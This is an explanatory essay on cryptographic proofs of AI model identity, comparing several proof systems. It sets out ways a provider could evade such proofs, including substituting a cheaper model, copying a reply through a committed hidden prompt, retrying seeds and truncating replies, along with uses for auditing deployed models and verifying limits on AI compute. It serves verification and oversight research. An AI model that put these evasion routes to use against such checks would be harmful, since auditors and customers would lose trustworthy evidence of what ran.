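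A provider could test the integer model against the floating-point version it normally sells by randomly assigning real customers' requests to one or the other, on the same GPUs, and comparing how often each completes the task. It should also record how often an honest proof fails and what each request costs with and without a proof. Measuring the difference in success rates to within about 0.3 percentage points would take roughly 29,000 tasks if each were tried on both versions and outcomes changed as often as they did for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K. It would take many more if the two versions served separate groups of customers.

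If the integer model does about as well as FP8 on long tasks, a provider that already sells FP8 can't reasonably refuse exact proofs over accuracy, only over computing time. If it does clearly worse, buyers would give up quality on every request for a guarantee they may rarely use, and checks on the native run would suit most of them better. Current provers could not cover the longest tasks in such a trial. Sable ran out of GPU memory on a 32,768-token text, and FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens.

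## What an accepted proof establishes about the provider

Suppose a customer accepts an exact proof whose soundness error is so small that the provider could not realistically have cheated by luck. The customer now knows that y = F(W, x, r) for the weights behind a particular commitment. To conclude that the provider ran the model it sold, the customer also needs to know that those weights are the advertised model's, that the equation covers the whole reply, and that the verifier program checks what the soundness theorem assumes. A larger field or a smaller error bound doesn't help establish any of these.

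### From the model's name to the commitment

A commitment identifies a file of numbers but doesn't by itself link that file to a named model. If the model is open, anyone can check the link by recomputing the commitment, because Solberg publishes the program that converts the original bfloat16 weights to the integer version, and the program always gives the same result. The model's name then refers only to the integer version, so a seller who quotes the original's benchmark scores is describing a slightly different model.

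If the commitment also hides the weights, as FlashProve's does, it mixes in secret random values. The provider would have to publish those values as well as the weights before anyone else could recompute the commitment.

If a model is closed, a valid proof about committed weights does not show that they are the advertised model's weights, because there is no public file to compare them with. A provider could commit to a small model under a large model's name, and all its proofs would be valid. FlashProve-Next also hides the number of layers, their width and whether the model uses experts, so the customer could not tell from the proof that the model was too small.

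An auditor with access to the weights could recompute the commitment inside the company and confirm that it belongs to the model sold under that name. A public record is easier to arrange, but it shows only that the weights stay the same, not what they are. If the provider has to publish one commitment per model where every customer sees the same entry and nobody can change it later, the provider cannot give some customers a cheaper model's commitment or quietly replace the model after the reviews come out.

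*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) proposes attaching test results to the committed weights. The provider runs the model on a set of test questions, proves the outputs, and packages the proofs as a certificate. Customers can later check that the model serving them has the same weights. This looks practical for simple tests. FlashProve could prove the one-letter answers to all of MMLU's questions in 586 batches of 24, which would take about 36 hours on one H100 if every question fits into 1,024 tokens. The proofs would fill about 264 GB. But a certified score doesn't establish which model the provider is running, because a small model trained on the test questions could get the same score.

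### From the commitment to the reply

By default, a FlashProve proof covers a single token. That is enough for a multiple-choice answer or a filter that outputs "allow" or "block", but it leaves most of a longer reply unchecked. If a cheaper model writes 199 tokens and the committed model generates the 200th, the proof of the last token is still valid, because the first 199 are part of the committed model's input. Proving all 200 tokens separately could take about half an hour of GPU time, even in full batches, and produce 3.8 GB of proofs.

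| | Generated tokens covered | Random sampling | Stopping too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve, default | One | Not checked | Not detected |
| FlashProve, optional policy | All, by a looser standard | Not checked | Not detected |
| Sable | All | Checked, with a seed that depends on the customer's nonce | Detected |
| FlashProve-Next | A random sample | Checked against a committed rule | Covered by a committed rule |

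The looser standard leaves the provider some choice. If two tokens are acceptable at each of 20 positions, the provider can pick from about a million replies, all with valid proofs. FlashProve-Next also leaves the provider some choice, since its default threshold allows violations in just under half of the tokens.

Stopping early can reverse the meaning of an answer. If "You can cancel at any time, but you will lose your deposit" is cut off at the comma, the customer doesn't learn about the lost deposit. According to Solberg, FlashProve would accept the first half as a complete, shorter reply. Sable rejects it unless the reply has reached the maximum length. That maximum is part of the claim, along with the stop tokens and the temperature, so the customer has to check that these are the settings it asked for. Otherwise the provider could set the maximum to six tokens, and Sable would accept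 a reply that stopped there.

When replies are sampled, the customer has to influence the seed, or the provider can retry until it gets a reply it wants. Suppose a model recommends a certain brand in 1% of its replies to some question. A provider that chooses the seed itself needs about 100 attempts to get that recommendation, and it can stop most of them after a few words. The proof of the final reply is valid and doesn't reveal the discarded attempts.

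With Sable's nonce, the provider would instead have to refuse about 99 requests for each one it answers, which customers would notice if they kept count. Solberg also suggests that customers send a nonce only after the provider has committed to answering. In FlashProve-Next, the customer and the provider each contribute a nonce, and the provider can try many values for its own. Song excludes these retries from the guarantee. They would be harder to exploit if the provider had to publish its value before it saw the customer's.

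Hidden prompts need a commitment for a similar reason. Suppose the provider could fill in the hidden part of the prompt after the fact. It could have a cheap model write the reply, then give the expensive model this hidden instruction:

"Repeat the following text exactly."

A provider can use a cheap model to write a reply, then put that reply in a hidden prompt that tells the committed model to copy it. The resulting proof is valid, but it establishes only that some hidden prompt leads the committed model to this reply, which is true of almost any reply. Sable therefore shows the customer the full token sequence, and Song has the provider commit to both the hidden prompts and the rules for inserting them.

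A commitment to a hidden prompt doesn't reveal the prompt, which could include an instruction to favour the provider's own products. Customers learn from an accepted proof only that the provider used the committed prompt. They can also see when the provider replaces the commitment.

Replies from commercial AI services often include text that the main model did not generate. Song does not guarantee that the results of external tools are true, so a provider could still steer an answer with a false search result. The first version also does not cover other models, such as one that summarizes the main model's hidden reasoning or a classifier that screens its output, unless the provider commits to them separately.

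### From the theorem to the software

FlashProve's soundness theorem does not cover the C++ verifier that customers run, so its bound does not account for bugs in that program. A verifier whose hash leaves out the polynomial g, as in the earlier example, would accept forged proofs every time, even though a theorem about the correct protocol would remain true. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the verifier has an exploitable bug, the overall risk is at least 1 in 1,000, even with a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³.

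The tests that compared the C++ verifier with the Lean one are good evidence against ordinary mistakes. They are weaker evidence that the C++ verifier is safe from an attacker, who would look for a strange input that nobody tested. When a lot of money depends on a disputed answer, it would make sense to run the slower Lean verifier too.

Someone still has to check that the theorem states the intended guarantee. This check matters more than usual because, as Constantin reports, Anthropic's model Claude helped build FlashProve. The team wrote the main security guarantees in Lean partly because Claude's choices can be hard to audit. Lean checks every step of a proof, but it cannot detect that a definition leaves out the stopping rule by mistake. Pogorelec mentions an interactive visualizer that helps people read the Lean statements.

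Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's developers, had tried this approach on VEIL, a tool that adds zero knowledge to existing proof systems. VEIL relies on thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments, and Claude formalized the main theorems. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal writes that the result was strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions. But the definitions and theorem statements that people have to read can run to a thousand lines.

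The other gap, between the protocol and the running code, may become easier to close. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such work used to take experts years. Proving that a fast verifier accepts exactly the same proofs as the Lean one is harder than ruling out common security bugs, but the verifier is the only program that must be correct for soundness to hold.

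Song labels each technical claim about FlashProve-Next by whether it rests on a Lean proof, a proof on paper, an assumption, a measurement or an estimate. Buyers need this information because "formally verified" can describe one part of a system and not the part that matters most to them.

### Having a computation is different from running it

If all of this is in order, the proof shows that a valid computation exists and that the prover had it. Showing that one exists is not enough, because a commitment is much shorter than the weights. Many different files must share the same 32-byte hash, even though nobody can find two of them, so whatever the reply is, some weights with that hash would probably produce it.

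Cryptographers use a stronger property called knowledge soundness. It requires that if a prover can convince the verifier, an efficient procedure could extract the hidden values, given full access to that prover and the ability to rerun it on different challenges. The prover must therefore have had the weights and the intermediate results, or enough information to reconstruct them. Song requires this property for FlashProve-Next, and states that the system's claim is "not about which GPU executed what".

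The machine that makes the proof is often different from the one that answered. Pogorelec reports that FlashProve's prover runs on a single 80 GB GPU with about 290 GB of ordinary memory, loading the weights one segment at a time, whereas serving the model took eight GPUs. A provider could answer in one country and make the proof in another, or pay another company to make it.

With an open model, anyone can prove that the model gives a certain reply to a certain prompt. To show that a particular provider sent the reply, the customer also needs the provider's digital signature.

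An accepted proof gives little information about when the provider ran the model. A fresh nonce shows that the provider made its random choices after the customer sent the nonce. But when the model always picks the highest-scoring token, Sable's nonce has no effect, and a server can store the proof and send it again to the next person who asks the same question. Solberg considers this harmless because a new run would give the same answer, but such a proof can't show that a machine was working at a certain time.

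Song argues that this separation does not help a provider save money, because computing a valid record later costs at least as much as honest inference. A provider may even use speculative decoding, a standard way to speed up inference. A small model drafts the reply, and the large model checks it in a single pass, keeping only the tokens that its own sampling rule would have chosen. If every final token follows that rule, the customer gets the text the large model would have written alone and has no reason to object to the draft.

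The proof also doesn't show what else happened on the provider's machines. The provider could have stored the customer's prompt, sold it, or trained another model on it.

### Matching a deployed model to an evaluated one

Model-identity proofs are most useful when people need to know that two models are the same. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarizes a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, held by the research organization FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. One application that attracted a lot of attention was proving which version of a model is running. An auditor or user could then tell whether the running model is the version that outside evaluators tested or a modified one to which their results no longer apply.

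The evaluators would ask for proofs during their tests and publish the commitment with their results. Customers would later check their own replies against the same commitment. This avoids the main difficulty with closed models, because neither side needs to see the weights. The commitment doesn't have to correspond to a well-known name either, as long as it is the same in both places.

Instead of requiring a proof of every reply, evaluators can collect all the replies first and then ask for proofs of 50 chosen at random. If another model wrote a tenth of the replies, the chance that all 50 came from the right model is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The other model might be better than the one being tested. Сизов (2026) points out in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report on FlashProve, that a company could secretly use a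 more expensive model to raise its test results.

Even with identical weights, the evaluation results apply to the public model only if it runs under similar conditions. A different hidden prompt can change how a model behaves, and so can removing a filter that blocked dangerous answers during the test. The evaluators' commitment would therefore have to cover the prompts and filters too. The provider would also have to serve the proved version to both the evaluators and the public, rather than giving the evaluators an integer model and the public a floating-point one.

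Anthropic also lists internal security among the possible uses. An employee or intruder with access to the servers might replace a model with a tampered version. The company's security team already has the real weights and can compute the commitment itself, so it doesn't have to trust anyone about which weights the commitment represents. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that this gives developers a reason to build such systems, and that Anthropic had publicly committed to a prototype. But proofs would not reveal an intruder who copies the weights without changing them.

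A customer of a routing service can use the proofs in the same way, to check that the reply comes from the model it selected. According to Сизов, nobody at Anthropic or any other lab plans to deploy FlashProve yet.

### Claims that need other evidence

Another proposed use is checking companies' claims about their work with AI. In the examples that Сизов quotes from Anthropic's researchers, a developer says that a leading security model checked a software library for vulnerabilities, and a company says that a suitable model approved its business plan. A proof can show that the model gave the quoted answer to a particular prompt. To judge the claim, the reader also needs to see that prompt, because most models would approve a plan if told to "Find reasons to praise this plan."

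The company can also choose which run to publish. If the security model misses a serious flaw in one run out of ten, the company needs about ten runs to get a clean report, and the proof of that report is still valid. Preventing this requires a seed from an outside party and a record of the company's earlier prompts and attempts.

According to Constantin, Anthropic suggests that regulators could check whether a provider's chips were serving approved models. Anthropic itself says that the proofs could contribute to a toolkit for verifying limits on the pace of AI development. Verifying a limit is harder than checking individual replies, because it requires evidence that no more than a certain amount of other work took place, and proofs of replies show only that at least some amount of approved work did. A data centre could produce a million valid proofs for an approved model and use the rest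 of its chips to train a forbidden one.

Other methods discussed in *AViD Workshop 2026* address that question more directly. Confidential computing relies on secure hardware and concerns a particular machine, although it offers limited protection against physical attacks. Inspectors could log a data centre's inputs and outputs and recompute a random sample. They could also require proof that a chip has erased its memory, which would limit what the chip can do in secret. Power sensors can't identify a model's weights, but they detect work that the operator didn't report.
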